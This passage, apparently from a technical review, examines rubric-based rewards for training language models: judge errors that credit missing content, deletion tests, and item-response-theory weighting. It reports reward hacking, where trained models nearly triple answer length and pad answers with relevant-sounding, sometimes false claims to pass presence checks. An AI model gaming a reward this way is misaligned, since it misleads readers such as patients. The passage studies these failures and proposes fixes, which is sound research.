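| Being correct throughout | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Avoiding a particular fault | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

Disclaimers improved most, probably because a model can add "consult your doctor" to almost any medical answer. Style items started high and gained little. The items in the first row are mostly presence checks and carry about 20 times as much weight as the truth checks in the fourth row. A label such as "factual" or "objective" could cover both rows, although the model improved far more on one than the other.

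### Credit for missing content

These gains are real only if the judge's verdicts are right. Mahmoud and colleagues compared training with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger one, gpt-oss-120b. At regular intervals, they measured the share of credit from items the training judge had newly begun to pass that three leading models all rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%.

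In about 35% of the mistaken verdicts, the judge treated something the response only implied as if it were stated. For example, a judge might pass the altitude item in the egg rubric because the response said that eggs take longer in the mountains, which suggests a lower boiling point but doesn't state it. In another 21%, the judge accepted a loose match of topic, such as any comment about altitude and boiling. A further 36% involved items with several parts, only some of which the response met. Rubric writers can reduce this last kind of error by testing one thing per item.

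The stronger judge made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but only about a seventh as many. Some of the mistakes counted for both judges may not have been mistakes, because on a separate set of answers graded by human experts, the three leading models' joint verdicts matched the experts only slightly better than the weak judge's did (about 0.80 against 0.75, where 1 is a perfect match). But HealthBench scores also favor the stronger judge. The model trained with it finished at 0.316, while the one trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 and then slipped to 0.277.

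Fan and Yoon tested more directly whether credit depends on what a response contains. They took 1,000 responses that had passed an item during training, and had GPT-5.5 delete everything needed to meet that item. For comparison, it also made versions without some generic statements that were irrelevant to the item. The table gives the share of passes that survived each deletion:

| Judge | Required content deleted | Generic statements deleted |
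|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

If the judges had checked the responses carefully, almost no passes should have remained after the first deletion. Some may have remained because the editing was incomplete. Others may come from responses that never contained the required content, in which case the original pass was a mistake. Even so, the rates are worryingly high for judges whose scores are used to train a model.

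In one example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent, and whether this varies by region. A rubric item requires the response to ask where the patient lives, but the judge passed a response that only mentioned that guidelines differ between regions. Fan and Yoon point out that changing weights can't fix an item worded as "considers the patient's location", because a vague remark would still earn the credit. The rubric's author has to write "asks for the patient's location" instead.

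A single mistake like this can reverse what the model learns from a response. Suppose four responses score 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, and 0.2 of the first score is for content that response doesn't contain. Its score is above the group's average of 0.625, so training reinforces it. Without that 0.2, it would score 0.5, below the new average of 0.575, and training would discourage it.

Fan and Yoon have the judge give three scores for each item: whether the response satisfies the item, whether it contains the required content, and whether the evidence supports it. The item's credit is the lowest of the three. Removing these evidence checks lowered results by 1.2 points on HealthBench's hardest conversations and 2.6 on the dental questions.

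These errors occur on items that require a specific statement or action, which seem the easiest to check. Even if an author correctly labels such an item factual, the training judge may reward responses that lack the fact. Before relying on the label in training, a developer could run the deletion test on a sample of factual items, using the judge that will provide the reward.

### Higher factual scores, less accurate answers

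A better judge doesn't solve the whole problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three leading models compare responses from before and after training with the stronger judge. With the rubric, they preferred the trained model's response on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the original model's response on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubric, from 1 to 7, suggest why:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
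|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Responses had nearly tripled in length. When presence checks carry most of a rubric's weight, adding another relevant-sounding statement can earn points and seldom loses any, even if the statement is false.

Factual correctness may have dropped only because the trained model makes more claims per response, since the rating scale counts errors. Suppose 5% of a model's claims are false. A response with 20 claims would contain one error on average, and a response with 60 would contain three, which is enough to move the rating from 5 to 3. The researchers found that responses that met more presence checks contained more false claims, but the proportion of false claims hardly changed. Even if the trained model makes no more errors per claim than before, a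 patient who reads the whole answer will encounter more of them.

The instructions also tilted the comparison somewhat by requiring judges to score a long response with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. Many users would agree with that standard, but another instruction might have produced a smaller difference.

Research agents show the same tension between coverage and accuracy. Sharma and colleagues cite figures of 111 citations per report at 81% accuracy for Gemini's agent, and 31 at 90% for Perplexity's. That is about 90 good citations and 21 bad ones per report for Gemini, and 28 good and 3 bad for Perplexity. Items that reward good citations would favour Gemini, while items that penalise bad ones would favour Perplexity.

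A developer who wants a more truthful model should be wary of giving more weight to all items labelled factual. In a rubric like the medical ones above, nearly all the extra weight would go to presence checks, which could make responses longer and add false claims. It would be better to give more weight to the few truth checks, or to penalise false statements, provided the judge can recognise them. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest reweighting and targeted penalties as next steps but haven't tested them.

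For the same reason, a score for factual items is easier to interpret if the developer splits it into the share of expected facts that the response includes and the number of false claims that it makes.

### How much an item counts and how much it reveals

Even when every verdict is correct, an item's weight is a poor guide to its effect on training. Suppose all eight responses to the question about the adrenaline injector tell the parent to call an ambulance. That item adds the same amount to every score, so it can't affect which responses are above average. If four of the eight mention giving the used injector to the ambulance crew, that item helps determine what the model learns, even though it is much less important.

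One can estimate an item's influence by multiplying its weight by the standard deviation of its verdicts, which is √(p(1 − p)) if a proportion p of responses meet the item. An essential item with weight 5 that 98% of responses meet has an influence of 5 × 0.14 = 0.7. An optional item with weight 2 that half of them meet has an influence of 2 × 0.5 = 1.0. This might be one reason removing the tiers made so little difference in Gunjal and colleagues' experiment.

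Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, make a related argument. An item's points set how much it should count, but they are no measure of how well its verdict separates good responses from poor ones. The researchers borrow a model from educational testing, in which exam questions differ in difficulty and in how sharply they distinguish strong students from weak ones:

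probability of meeting the item = Φ(a(z − b))

Here z is the response's overall quality, b is the item's difficulty, a is the item's discrimination, and Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1. When quality equals difficulty, the probability is one half. The larger a is, the more steeply the probability rises as quality improves. A network predicts a and b from the wording of the prompt and the item, and the system updates the network with new verdicts during training. The reward is the value of z that best fits all the verdicts, given a prior assumption about the range of quality. Two responses with the same number of points can therefore get different rewards.

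Under this model, an item that half of similar responses meet provides about five times as much information about quality as an equally discriminating item that 98% meet. Doubling an item's discrimination quadruples the information it provides about responses that have an even chance of meeting it. Yazdani and colleagues prove that once items differ in difficulty or discrimination, no fixed set of points makes the best use of the verdicts at every level of quality.

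In experiments with a 4-billion-parameter model, this reward raised the share of items met by 1.7 percentage points over a reward based on points, averaged across four datasets. On the hard items in medicine and science, the gain was 2.8 to 5.6 percentage points. Each condition had only one training run. The measure also counts every item equally, which puts a model trained to follow the points at a slight disadvantage. The system can choose the most informative items to grade, and when it graded only half the items, results stayed within 0.1 percentage points of the points-based reward with every item graded.

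Discrimination seems harder than difficulty to predict from an item's wording. The researchers tested how well the model could predict one verdict on a response from the other verdicts on the same response, using a measure on which guessing scores 50. The model scored 79.5, but a version that gave every item the same discrimination scored 79.4.

The method also assumes that all the items in a rubric reflect one underlying quality. The mortgage responses don't fit that assumption, because A is strong on facts and weak on clarity, and B is the reverse. If clarity varies independently of the facts, and most items are factual, the model will tend to give the clarity items low discrimination and little weight. An item can have low discrimination because the judge's verdicts on it are unreliable, or because it measures something important that the rest of the rubric leaves out.
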